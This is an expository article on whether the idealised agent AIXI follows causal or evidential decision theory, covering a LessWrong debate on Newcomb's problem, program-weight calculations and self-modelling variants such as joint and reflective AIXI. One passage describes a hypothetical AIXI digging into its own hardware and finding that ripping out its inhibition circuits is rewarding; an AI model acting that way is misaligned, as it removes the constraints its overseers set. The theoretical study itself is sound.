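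Savage's theory describes AIXI's formula most exactly. It uses the same ingredients and, like AIXI, leaves open whether P_a reflects what an action causes or what it indicates. One can still fairly call AIXI causal if its programs are outside the agent's control, as Savage's states and Lewis's dependency hypotheses are supposed to be, because Savage's theory and CDT then give the same answer. A program that makes the contents of a sealed box depend on the agent's choice does not meet this condition.

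## What would AIXI do in Newcomb's problem?

AIXI takes both boxes if it is nearly certain that the opaque box is already full or empty. It takes only the opaque box if it gives enough weight to programs in which its action determines the contents. People who have argued about AIXI and Newcomb's problem disagree mostly about which of these beliefs it would hold.

The longest argument dates from September 2014, when Nate Soares posted *Newcomblike problems are the norm* on LessWrong. Soares argued that situations like Newcomb's problem are common because people reveal how they make decisions, for example through facial expressions, and others act on what they notice. In the comments, lackofcheese, V_V, private_messaging and nshepperd debated what AIXI would do if it met Newcomb's predictor.

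### The positions in the debate

lackofcheese thought that AIXI resembled a CDT agent and would take both boxes. Someone has to tell a CDT agent how the world works, while AIXI learns this for itself, but both treat their choice as coming from outside the world they are modelling. By the time AIXI chooses, its observations should have convinced it that the contents are settled, and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more.

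V_V replied that AIXI is a learning method, so nobody should expect it to beat a coin toss in a game it plays only once. If it played repeatedly, it would learn that taking one box brings more reward and would soon take one box every time, as would much simpler learning programs. lackofcheese objected that Newcomb's problem concerns a single choice by an agent that already understands the rules, and that AIXI should get the same information as any other player.

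V_V then pointed out that an AIXI that understood the rules would need a long history of learning English and solving problems. Its choice would depend on that history and on the universal Turing machine that sets the lengths of its programs. V_V thought it might behave as if it followed CDT, EDT, UDT or some approximation of them, and that nobody could find out which without running it. AIXI would still plan by expectimax, whichever theory its behaviour resembled. For example, if it had been rewarded for giving EDT's answers, it might expect more reward for giving them again.

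private_messaging argued that AIXI has no built-in idea of which physical object is itself. It learns that it controls a robot arm because the arm's movements follow its outputs. If a predictor calculates the same outputs and fills the box accordingly, the contents follow AIXI's outputs just as reliably. AIXI then has no reason to see the predictor's copy of its action as less its own than the arm. If it could see the box but not the arm, the box is what it would learn to control.

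lackofcheese answered that a CDT agent would also take one box if it believed that its action determined the contents. The problem is supposed to rule out this belief, because the player knows that the predictor filled or left the box beforehand.

### How much weight does one-boxing need?

lackofcheese sorted the environment programs by what they imply about the opaque box. In a full-box program the money is there whatever AIXI does, and in an empty-box program it is missing whatever AIXI does. In a matching program, the box turns out to be full if AIXI takes only that box and empty if it takes both.

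| Kind of program | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Full-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty-box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Matching | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

lackofcheese thought that AIXI would take both boxes as long as the full-box and empty-box programs outweighed the matching ones. A short calculation, which does not come from the debate, shows that they need to outweigh them by a factor of about a thousand. Suppose that AIXI's reward is the number of dollars it receives and that its choice affects nothing later. Let F, E and M be the posterior weights of the full-box, empty-box and matching programs, and suppose that they add up to 1. The expected rewards are

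$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,(F+M)$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 1{,}001{,}000\,F+1{,}000\,E+1{,}000\,M=1{,}000{,}000\,F+1{,}000$$

Taking one box instead of both changes AIXI's expected payoff by $1,000,000M − $1,000, where M is the matching programs' share of the weight, so AIXI takes one box exactly when M is greater than 1/1000. If the matching programs had only 1% of the weight, AIXI would expect $9,000 more from taking one box than from taking both.

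The threshold also limits how much longer the matching program can be than its rivals if AIXI is to take one box. Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's history, a matching program and an empty-box program. AIXI takes one box if the matching program is 9 bits longer, which gives it 1/513 of the total weight, but takes both if it is 10 bits longer, which gives it 1/1,025. If a full-box program of the same length as the empty-box program also fits the history, the matching program can be at most 8 bits longer than either for AIXI to take one box.

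A predictor that is right 99% of the time hardly changes this. If the matching programs include a 1% error rate, they need a weight of 1/980 instead of 1/1,000 for AIXI to take one box. The sizes of the prizes matter much more, because the threshold is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. private_messaging suggested putting $999,999 in the transparent box. AIXI would then take one box only if the matching programs had more than 99.9999% of the weight.

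lackofcheese's list leaves out contrary programs, in which the box is full only if AIXI takes both. Their weight counts against the matching programs, so M has to exceed the weight of the contrary programs by 1/1000. A contrary program may be no longer than a matching one, since it only reverses the rule. An AIXI that knew nothing about the predictor might therefore give both kinds similar weight, and take both boxes even if M were well above 1/1000. It needs some evidence that the predictor usually gets it right.

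### The evidence before the first game

V_V thought the description of the problem settled the matter, because if AIXI has enough evidence that the predictor is accurate, most of its weight must be on programs in which the box's contents match its next decision.

lackofcheese replied that an accurate predictor only has to be right about the decision AIXI actually makes. Suppose AIXI is going to take both boxes. An empty-box program then describes the situation correctly, including the predictor's success. It also implies that AIXI would have found nothing if it had taken one box, but no observation can contradict this once AIXI has taken both. Evidence of accuracy therefore does not by itself favour matching programs over empty-box programs.

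To show how AIXI could learn the rules without playing, lackofcheese imagined it watching 1,000 other players. AIXI sees the predictor put money into some of the boxes, then each player choose and open a box, and the prediction is right every time. AIXI's own two boxes stay in view throughout, and nobody touches them.

Both sides agreed that AIXI would learn from this that predictions match choices. If the players' choices followed no pattern, a program that listed the choices and predictions separately would need about 1,000 bits for each. A program that links them needs only one list, so its weight is about 2^1000 times as large.

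The dispute was over how the link applies to AIXI's own game. lackofcheese expected the surviving programs to describe a predictor that inspects players and then fills their boxes, so AIXI's box would already be full or empty like everyone else's. A matching program would need an exception for AIXI, making the contents of its box depend on a particular action in the program's input. The exception makes the program longer without explaining anything AIXI has seen.

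private_messaging estimated that such an exception would take less than a hundred bits, which AIXI could easily make up for, because a camera supplies hundreds of bits of new information in a fraction of a second. But new information helps matching programs only if their rivals predict it less well. Up to the moment AIXI opens the box, a matching program and an empty-box program that are otherwise the same predict exactly the same percepts. Their relative weights therefore stay where their lengths put them, however much AIXI watches. An exception of 100 bits would leave the matching program with a weight of about 2^(−100), far below 1/1000.

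private_messaging had a better argument about the rival programs. A program that works out the prediction by running AIXI's formula is impossible, because the formula is uncomputable, whereas a matching program can simply read the action from its input. lackofcheese answered that the predictor does not have to run the formula, since it can reason about what AIXI will do. A rival program does not need even that much, because it can state in a single bit that AIXI's box is empty.

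Another commenter, SilentCal, described a predictor that simulates AIXI for a long but limited time and fills the box only if the simulation shows that AIXI will take one box. Since AIXI can simulate the predictor, the predictor's simulation would have to include a simulation of the predictor, and so on, until the time ran out. AIXI would foresee this, conclude that the box was empty and take both boxes.

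lackofcheese proposed a predictor that looks for a proof instead. It reasons that AIXI will have worked out whether the box is full, that taking both boxes is better in either case, and that AIXI will therefore take both. It leaves the box empty, and AIXI leaves with $1,000. SilentCal accepted this argument. It is sound if AIXI has already ruled out matching programs, but it cannot be used to show that AIXI would rule them out.

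The program lengths also depend on whether AIXI sees the boxes being filled, which the debaters did not discuss. If the predictor fills them out of sight, one short rule covers all 1,000 games, namely that a box is full when the player takes only that box. A program that applies this rule to AIXI's robot arm as it does to the other players' hands is a matching program and needs no exception. In lackofcheese's version, however, AIXI watches the money go in, so a program has to output that observation before the player chooses. The rule then has to derive the player's choice from the contents, and it cannot be extended to AIXI's game because the program does not generate AIXI's action.

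lackofcheese's case for two-boxing is therefore strongest when AIXI has seen how the predictor works and knows a good deal about ordinary physics, in which money does not appear in sealed boxes. It is weaker when AIXI knows only that the opened boxes have always matched the choices.

V_V's point about the universal Turing machine also applies here, because changing the machine can easily change the difference in length between two programs by more than 9 bits. Hutter regarded the choice of machine as a minor matter, and data often makes up for such differences, but before the first game AIXI has seen nothing that separates the matching programs from the others. More generally, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that for any computable policy that keeps a minimum expected reward, there is a universal machine on which AIXI follows that policy. The machine gives most of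 the weight to programs that give no further reward after any departure from the policy. AIXI's choice in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on the universal machine as well as on its formula.

### Programs that wait for the action

lackofcheese described matching programs as magical, since they seem to make money appear in or disappear from a closed box. nshepperd replied that a program does not need to represent the contents at all until something AIXI observes depends on them. It can leave that part of the calculation unfinished, read AIXI's action, and only then work out what is in the box. At no point does the money appear or vanish.

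nshepperd's example was a program that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe the physical world apart from the machine running AIXI, and it adds AIXI's actions as further axioms about the signals on that machine's output wires. To produce the next bit of a percept, it looks for a proof that the input wire carries a 1 or a proof that it carries a 0, and outputs whichever it finds first. nshepperd thought that such a program would be fairly simple, would get ordinary physics right and would let AIXI's decision control the contents of the box.

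The axioms determine whether the decision controls the contents. If they imply that the predictor left the box empty, the program finds the same answer whatever AIXI does, so it is an empty-box program that does its calculations late. If they imply only that the prediction agrees with the signal on the output wires, it is a matching program. If they don't relate the prediction to the signal, there may be no proof, in which case the program stops producing output.

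lackofcheese objected that a program of this kind would not explain why the predictor succeeds with everyone else, and that a special rule for AIXI would again add to its length. The objection is fair if the link applies only to AIXI's wires. It has less force if the axioms contain a general statement that the predictor is accurate, because that statement covers the other players too.

Hutter's definition allows a program to wait for AIXI's action before determining what the box contains, because AIXI sees inside the box only after it has chosen. private_messaging suggested that one could turn AIXI into a CDT agent by excluding programs that read an action before producing the observations that precede it. This would not be enough, because a program can output everything AIXI sees before the choice, read the action and then determine what the box contains.

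### Programs that stop when the prediction is wrong

V_V proposed a program that assumes a particular prediction from the start, so AIXI's action can't change what is in the opaque box. If the action contradicts the prediction, the program runs forever without output. In one version, the predictor expects AIXI to take one box and fills the opaque box, so the program runs forever if AIXI takes both. In the other, the predictor expects AIXI to take both and leaves the opaque box empty, so the program runs forever if AIXI takes only one.

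Suppose that these two programs are the only ones left and have equal weight. AIXI counts a program that has stopped as paying nothing.

| | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Program that assumes one box (weight 1/2) | $1,000,000 | Stops |
| Program that assumes both boxes (weight 1/2) | Stops | $1,000 |
| AIXI's expected reward | $500,000 | $500 |
| Expected reward if the surviving weight is rescaled to 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

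AIXI takes one box. The last row shows what EDT would calculate. To evaluate taking one box, an EDT agent discards every possibility in which it takes both, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. In AIXI, the self-stopping programs have the same effect as this discarding, so the calculation resembles conditioning on the action even though AIXI's posterior weights are the same for both actions.

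AIXI does not imitate EDT exactly, because it does not rescale. It multiplies the value EDT assigns to each action by the weight of the programs that the action leaves running. This matters if AIXI has a long future ahead. Suppose AIXI expects to earn another $100 million after the game under any program still running, and the program that assumes one box has a weight of 0.4 while the other has 0.6. Taking one box is then worth 0.4 × $101,000,000 = $40.4 million, and taking both is worth 0.6 × $100,001,000, or about $60 million. AIXI takes both boxes because that action is less likely to end the interaction, whereas EDT would still recommend taking one.

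lackofcheese's objection was that a self-stopping program is always longer than the same program without the test, and that no evidence would justify the extra length. V_V replied that the test costs only a few bits, so a fixed amount of evidence should be enough to make up for it.

If every other program is an ordinary full-box or empty-box program, AIXI takes one box once more than 1/1001 of the weight is on programs that assume it will take one box and stop if it doesn't. The margin is again about 9 bits, and the test for when to stop might well be that short. But a program can just as easily stop when the action agrees with the prediction, and such programs push AIXI towards taking both boxes. Both kinds fit everything AIXI has seen before its first choice equally well, so they may largely cancel out. AIXI could therefore take one box without believing that its choice influences the contents,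 but before its first game it has little reason to favour the programs that would lead it to do so.

### Playing the game repeatedly

After its first game, AIXI has evidence about how the opaque box's contents relate to its actions, but this evidence is useful only if AIXI has tried both one-boxing and two-boxing.

Suppose AIXI has sometimes taken one box and sometimes both, in no simple pattern, and the contents have matched its choice every time. A matching program needs only one rule to reproduce the contents, because it reads the choices from its input. A program with fixed contents has to include a list of which boxes were full, which adds about one bit per game to its length. Even if the matching program starts out 100 bits longer, the gap shrinks to the 9-bit margin after about 91 games, and AIXI then takes one box. Self-stopping programs have the same disadvantage as those with fixed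 contents, because to have survived they must encode the action AIXI took in every game, which also adds about one bit per game.

private_messaging described how AIXI's choices might come to vary. AIXI lives in a house and receives a reward in every cycle in which the house contains at least a dollar. Sometimes it wants a million dollars to pay for better security. At other times it would rather not have so much money around, because that might attract burglars. It therefore takes both boxes in some games and one in others, and the predictor is right each time.

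lackofcheese thought that even then the matching programs would be too complicated. They would have to pick out the relevant actions from AIXI's whole history, perhaps the 5th, the 67th and the 166th, and so would need a routine for recognising when a game was taking place. But a program needs such a routine only once, whereas a list of contents grows with every game.

A more serious rival is a program that works out the box's contents from AIXI's circumstances, without reading its action. In private_messaging's story, such a program could fill the box whenever AIXI had reason to want only that box. AIXI's actions depend on its history, so a program that predicted its usual actions could fit the same record, and AIXI would again give more weight to the shorter of the two programs. An unusual action could distinguish them, but only if the predictor foresaw it and the rival program did not.

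If AIXI takes both boxes in every game against a perfect predictor, it finds the opaque box empty each time. An empty-box program and a matching program both predict this perfectly, so their relative weights do not change. AIXI therefore gets no reason to think that taking one box would pay, however many games it plays this way.

AIXI might still take one box as an experiment, since expectimax values information. Suppose that N games remain, the present one included, and that only matching and empty-box programs are left. If an empty-box program is right, the experiment costs $1,000. If a matching program is right, AIXI gains $999,000 in this game and in every later one. The experiment is worth making when

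$$M>\frac{1}{999N+1}$$

| Games remaining | Weight that matching programs need | Most extra bits against a single rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 9 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in a billion | 29 |

Each thousandfold increase in the number of games AIXI expects allows the matching rule only ten more bits. If the rule is 100 bits longer, the experiment is worthwhile only if AIXI expects more than 10^27 games. V_V's claim that AIXI would quickly learn to take one box is therefore true only if matching programs are fairly short or something else makes AIXI vary its choices. lackofcheese had conceded that AIXI would eventually try one box, but said this might take a very long time.

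Repetition can also make one-boxing sensible for ordinary causal reasons. Suppose the predictor expects AIXI to do what it did last time. Taking one box now costs $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the next game's box. AIXI can learn this from its percepts, and it will take one box in every game except the last, when it will take both and get $1,001,000. A CDT agent would do the same. lackofcheese had this kind of difference in mind when insisting that a repeated game is not Newcomb's problem. Soares's essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm* mentions the view that CDT handles repeated cases well enough, though Soares partly disagrees.

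### Predicting the policy instead of the act

V_V's remark that any simple learning program would come to take one box assumes that the predictor foresees each individual choice. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, instead study environments that respond to the agent's policy. Their agents are value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. The agents also sometimes try other actions at random, so a predictor can know how likely each action is without knowing which one the agent will take.

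Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that, given that the agent has that policy, every action it might take is at least as good as any alternative. In some environments no optimal policy is ratifiable, so the learner cannot settle on an optimal one.

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and takes only the opaque box 95% of the time. The predictor knows this frequency but not the individual choices, so it fills the opaque box in 95% of games, and the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner takes. The learner therefore averages $950,000 when it takes one box and $951,000 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. By the time it takes one box only 5% of the time, the averages have fallen to $50,000 and $51,000, but taking both still looks better. The only ratifiable policy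 is always to take both boxes, which earns $1,000 a game, although always taking one would earn $1,000,000.

If the predictor foresees each choice, the same learner gets $1,000,000 every time it takes one box and $1,000 every time it takes both, so it learns to take one box, as V_V expected.

The theorem does not apply directly to AIXI, which does not keep an average for each action. Except in ties, AIXI's formula selects one definite action after each history. Anyone who could predict its policy would therefore know each of its acts, and no random choice would make an act differ from the prediction. AIXI could still take both boxes forever because it had never tried taking only one, whereas the learner has tried both options and found that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

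The result does apply, more or less, to a version of AIXI that sometimes acts at random. Suppose the predictor knows what this agent's formula recommends but cannot foresee its random departures. If the formula recommends both boxes and a random departure makes the agent take only the opaque box, the agent finds it empty. That percept eliminates the programs in which the contents always match the action, but not those in which the contents are independent of such departures. Under the surviving programs, taking both boxes yields more. With this predictor, random exploration, which is often used to help agents that never try new things, would therefore lead the agent to two-box.

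### Would one-boxing make AIXI evidential?

The question came up again on LessWrong in November 2023, when the user "the gears to ascension" posted *Found Paper* (2023), asking for opinions on a decision theory paper. The commenter jacob_cannell wrote that AIXI uses EDT. Another, rotatingpaguro, had always thought that it uses CDT, because its programs take the action as an input and do not have to model why the agent chose it.

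jacob_cannell replied that AIXI's models can still link the box to the action. If AIXI has learned that the predictor is always right, its programs will have found a shortcut, which is to predict the contents from the action. They will then allow a full box only with one-boxing and an empty box only with two-boxing. jacob_cannell thought that CDT forbids such models because the contents do not depend causally on the choice. rotatingpaguro answered that the use of actions as inputs does not distinguish CDT from EDT, but did not develop the point.

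jacob_cannell is right that AIXI can hold such models. But an evidential agent does not need a matching program to take one box, because it treats the act itself as evidence that the box is full. Give AIXI only full-box and empty-box programs that never stop, and it takes both boxes however good the predictor's record is.

CDT does not forbid matching programs either. As in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, an agent can follow CDT while holding a false belief about its influence. A CDT agent that gave a probability of more than 1/1000 to the hypothesis that its act fixed the contents, and divided the rest between a full box and an empty one, would take one box by the same calculation as AIXI. lackofcheese used this fact against private_messaging, but it also means that taking one box would not rule out AIXI as an implementation of CDT.

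The self-stopping programs are a harder case for the label, because AIXI may take one box even though its action in these programs does not affect the contents. A defender of the label can say that AIXI believes its action affects whether it goes on receiving percepts. The program that has filled the box will stop if AIXI takes both, and AIXI treats this as a consequence of its action. Its choice then still fits Lewis's formula, with fixed weights and a value of zero wherever a program stops. But this belief is strange, since nothing in Newcomb's problem suggests that the world will end if the predictor makes a mistake.

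Two-boxing would not prove that AIXI implements CDT either. In Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT differ only for an agent that believes its action is correlated with the opaque box's contents but does not influence them, and AIXI's programs cannot represent such a correlation.

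## What changes when the agent models its own actions?

AIXI cannot represent such a correlation because none of its hypotheses describes the process that picks its actions. This is one objection to calling it an implementation of CDT. A person who follows CDT knows that they have a brain, that other people can study it, and that a blow to the head would stop them from deliberating. AIXI does not model itself in this way. Dai and Freeman argued about this in the forum exchange, and researchers have since designed several variants of AIXI that predict their own actions.

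### The exchange about AIXI's body

The first problem on Tyler's list was that AIXI would not understand that it has a body, because its thoughts are defined purely mathematically. Freeman thought this claim was wrong, but Dai defended it with an example.

Suppose a short program P computes a whole universe that contains a machine running AIXI. P neither reads actions nor outputs percepts, so it cannot serve as an environment program by itself. The simplest candidate adds two pieces of code to P. One takes each action from the program's input and writes it into the simulated universe at the machine's output ports, overriding whatever the simulated physics would have put there. The other reads the percepts off the machine's input ports and outputs them.

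Suppose AIXI considers an action that would crush its own processor but leave the ports intact. In the simulated universe the processor stops working, but the added code keeps writing AIXI's later actions at the output ports and keeps returning percepts. AIXI therefore expects to carry on as before. Tyler similarly worried that an AIXI controlling mining claws might dig into its own brain while exploring and find that ripping out its inhibition circuits was very rewarding.

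Freeman first replied that a machine running AIXI would be complicated, so if P were too simple to contain one, AIXI would be right to suspect that something irregular was inserting its behaviour into the world. This reply does not help much, because a short program can compute a universe that contains very complicated things.

His main reply was that once AIXI had seen enough of physics, of similar machines or of its own workings, the simplest hypothesis would be that ordinary physics produces its outputs. A program that could compute those outputs by itself would not need extra code to inject them, and would be shorter without it. AIXI would then expect its outputs to have no consequences after it destroyed itself.

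Dai answered that a program without injection code gives every action the same value, so it plays no part in AIXI's choice. The algebra supports him. Let c be the posterior weight of the programs that ignore AIXI's actions, and R the reward they lead AIXI to expect. The value of an action a is

$$V(a)=c\,R+(1-c)\,V_{\text{inj}}(a)$$

where V_inj(a) is the action's average value under the programs with injection code. The first term is the same for every action. Suppose that c is 0.999 and R is 4, and that under the injection programs digging next to the processor is worth 10 and digging elsewhere is worth 5. The totals are 4.006 and 4.001, so AIXI digs next to the processor, even though 99.9% of its weight is on programs in which its action makes no difference.

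Freeman also suggested that an AI able to predict part of its own behaviour could use those predictions to encode its outputs more efficiently. This would not help AIXI, because its programs receive the actions as free inputs and so gain no weight by predicting them. Freeman's reasoning applies to an agent whose hypotheses have to generate its actions as well as its percepts.

AIXI can still learn much about its body. If a program writes the actions onto the wires that lead from the processor to a robot arm, it simulates everything beyond those wires as ordinary physics. AIXI can learn from such a program that cutting off the arm would make its later actions useless, but not that damaging the processor would change which actions it sends. The mixture also contains programs that stop injecting actions once the processor breaks, but this rule makes them longer, and AIXI gets no direct evidence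 for it while its processor works.

Soares described a more practical version of the problem, in which an agent can open a box of prizes only by doing a long calculation, and the box destroys its contents if it detects too much heat from the agent. He argued that AIXI could not foresee the danger because it does not know that hardware computes its thoughts. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Cole Wyeth (2025) finds this example weak, since an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own calculations would learn which ones heat the box. He thinks the real difficulty arises when damage to the hardware changes the agent's decisions.

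His simplest case, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning such a room properly earns 10, that the robot misbehaves half the time and then earns nothing, and that working outside earns 6. If the history records what the robot did, not what AIXI's formula would have picked, AIXI sees that it acted badly and earned nothing, but it still expects 10 from acting well, so it keeps going back in. An earlier variant by Wyeth and Hutter, "hardened AIXI", works out at every step what its true choices were, so it can treat the corruption as part of the environment.

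### Injection as an intervention

In physical terms, the injection code does what the do-operator does in a causal graph. Without the code, the simulated processor's wiring and memory would determine the signal sent to the output ports. The code overwrites that signal with the program's input, so the processor's earlier state no longer affects the signal.

A program for Newcomb's problem could simulate AIXI's machine in full. The simulated predictor scans the processor, predicts that it will send the signal for taking both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty. The processor then sends that signal, and the injection code replaces it with whichever action AIXI is considering. If AIXI is considering taking one box, the program outputs an empty box as the next percept.

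In this program, the processor's design affects both the prediction and the processor's own signal, but nothing affects both the prediction and AIXI's action, because the action comes from outside the simulation. An EDT agent could reason that if it took one box, the processor must have been built differently and the predictor must have seen this. AIXI cannot reason this way, because in all of its programs the action is an input that nothing in the simulated past affects. Only a matching program links the prediction and the action, and it makes the prediction an effect of the action.

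### Does CDT require a self-model?

Lewis's formula does not use a probability for the act, so an agent can apply it without predicting what it will do. Wyeth makes the same point in a footnote, writing that for AIXI, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Some extensions of CDT add a further requirement. *Reflective Oracles* describes one from Joyce and the philosopher Allan Gibbard, called self-ratification. An action ratifies itself if it still has the best expected effects once the agent takes into account that it is performing that action. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, the first wins if the coins match, and each can predict the other accurately. If the first player shows heads, that is evidence that the second player foresaw it and will show tails, so the first would rather have shown tails. Showing heads therefore fails the test, and showing tails fails for the same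 reason, but tossing the coin passes.

An agent can apply this test only if it can treat its own action as evidence. AIXI's best action passes automatically, because learning that it is about to take that action changes none of AIXI's weights. A causal agent that learns from its past actions, as in Everitt and colleagues' sequential version of CDT, also needs some model of how it comes to act.

The missing self-model therefore makes AIXI a poor description of a robot with a body, but it does not disqualify AIXI under Lewis's formula. AIXI may still be causal only because it lacks a self-model. If so, a similar agent with a self-model should turn out to be evidential. The variants make it possible to check this.

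### One game for all the variants

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A "universe" here is a hypothesis that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose an agent considers only two universes and finds them equally likely. Both twins cooperate in one and both defect in the other.

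An agent that keeps these weights fixed while it compares actions gives its twin a 1/2 chance of cooperating either way. Cooperating is then worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1, and defecting is worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2, so it defects. An agent with the same hypotheses, prior weights and payoffs cooperates if it instead conditions on its action. Conditioning on cooperating rules out the universe in which both defect, and conditioning on defecting rules out the one in which both cooperate, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

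### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to give AIXI a self-model is to let Solomonoff's distribution predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses, written ν, give probabilities to actions as well as percepts, and its weights depend on the action it is considering:

$$w_\nu(h,a)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{\sum_{\nu'}w_{\nu'}\,\nu'(ha)}$$

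Here w_ν is the prior weight of ν, and ν(ha) is the probability ν gives to the history h followed by the action a. When the agent considers the action a, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which that action is likely. AIXI's weights w_q(h) don't include a probability for the action. Joint AIXI plans with the same expectimax calculation as AIXI, but its forecasts follow SAEDT, the theory in which an agent treats its next action as evidence. Given the two universes above, Joint AIXI cooperates.

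Wyeth and Hutter also describe a hybrid that shows how little the causal mixture differs from the evidential one. They turn each joint hypothesis into an environment by discarding its action probabilities, then mix the environments using weights that change only with the percepts. Joint AIXI mixes the hypotheses first and then discards the action probabilities. In the twin game, discarding first leaves one environment with a cooperating twin and one with a defecting twin, and the agent defects. Mixing first leaves a single forecast in which the twin does whatever the agent does.

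With the full set of hypotheses, the hybrid includes both kinds of forecast, because Solomonoff's joint distribution and AIXI's mixture paired with a suitable policy are among the hypotheses. It therefore gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either of those gives it. Wyeth and Hutter describe the hybrid as partly causal and partly evidential, but say that it evaluates both theories "by the standards of CDT" as it learns. An evidential forecast gains weight only if it predicts percepts better than its rivals.

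Joint AIXI has weaker proven learning guarantees than AIXI because it also models its own actions. Consider an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the reward always equals the action. A short program describes this environment, so AIXI's mixture assigns the correct sequence of rewards at least some fixed positive probability, however long the sequence and whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. Their proof uses an earlier result that, for some binary sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it, Solomonoff's distribution never becomes reliably confident of the copied bits.

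Such a sequence of actions has to be uncomputable, and in the theorem an adversary in effect chooses it. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's own actions are also harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual convergence results do not cover them. But joint AIXI might never produce a harmful sequence, and nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

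The failure also depends on the probability lost when programs stop. If the next-symbol probabilities are rescaled to always sum to 1, joint AIXI's mixture learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, including the copying environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

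### Self-models that leave the agent causal

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own actions. It keeps one mixture over policies it might be following and another over environments. It updates the policy weights only on actions and the environment weights only on percepts. It chooses by comparing the actions available in the present cycle, using its forecast of its own behaviour for later cycles. Each improvement becomes part of the history, so the agent learns to expect further improvements. Under certain assumptions, its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

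In the twin game, Self-AIXI would start with a 1/2 probability that it cooperates and, independently, a 1/2 probability that its twin does. Considering cooperation changes its beliefs about its own policy but not about its twin's, so it defects. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's prior treats its own policy and the rest of the world as independent, modelling itself as part of a universe leads to the same behaviour as modelling only an environment.

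An agent with a self-model can remain causal without independence. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* have a complete model of a world that contains them, and they follow CDT. This requires resolving a paradox. If two deterministic machines play the coin-matching game and each must predict the other's choice before making its own, no pair of choices is consistent.

A reflective oracle avoids the paradox by sometimes answering at random. A machine can query it about whether another machine, with access to the same oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer. For example, a machine can query whether it will itself return 1 more than half the time, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 exactly half the time, so there is no contradiction.

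An agent with a choice between actions 0 and 1 uses the oracle as follows. Its world model is a program that contains the agent's own program. To evaluate an action, the agent considers the same world with its output replaced by that action. It then asks the oracle about a machine that returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where u(1) and u(0) are the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can simply do what the oracle answers. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 yields $20 and action 1 yields $15. If these have utilities of 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375, the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

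The replacement affects only the agent's own output. If the world also contains its twin, the twin's program runs as before, even if the two programs are identical. If action 1 is defection and the twin game's payoffs are divided by 3, defecting yields 1/3 more whatever the twin does. The probability is then 2/3, and both agents defect. The paper proves that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection.

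Reflective AIXI extends the same idea to AIXI. Its hypotheses are environments that may use a reflective oracle, so they can include other reflective AIXI agents, whereas the programs in Hutter's original version cannot include other AIXI agents. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. Reflective AIXI still plans its own actions and treats them as inputs, so whether it implements CDT has the same answer as for AIXI.

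### Wyeth's action-evidential proposal

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines the joint distribution with a reflective oracle. Like joint AIXI, it predicts actions and percepts together, but the oracle lets its hypotheses represent the agent's own behaviour. The ordinary convergence results then apply to the actual history, and there is no longer a reason to treat the agent's actions as if an adversary chose them.

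The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected total reward conditional on h and a. It predicts its later actions with the same mixture that it uses to predict percepts, whereas AIXI assumes that it will take the best action in later cycles. Wyeth calls this rule action evidential decision theory, and he chose it because it does not presuppose that the agent will control its later actions.

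In the radiation example, such an agent can learn, without hardened AIXI's extra step, that it misbehaves half the time in the contaminated room. It then expects 5 from going in and 6 from staying out, so it stays out.

A different example, which Wyeth credits to a colleague, shows what the agent loses. The agent stands on one island and wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. An agent that knew these outcomes and planned ahead as AIXI does would jump in, because it would assume that it would then choose to swim. Wyeth's agent jumps only if it is more than 60% sure that it will swim, and it may never learn whether it would swim if it never jumps.

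Wyeth hoped to prove that an agent that is nearly certain of following its own rule will act almost optimally. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take. He has not yet studied how the agent plays against copies of itself, where its evidential reasoning should matter most. It is also unclear what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became almost certain of its next decision. It would have to evaluate the other actions by conditioning on events it considered nearly impossible, although it would never have to divide by zero, since its mixture gives every finite history positive probability.

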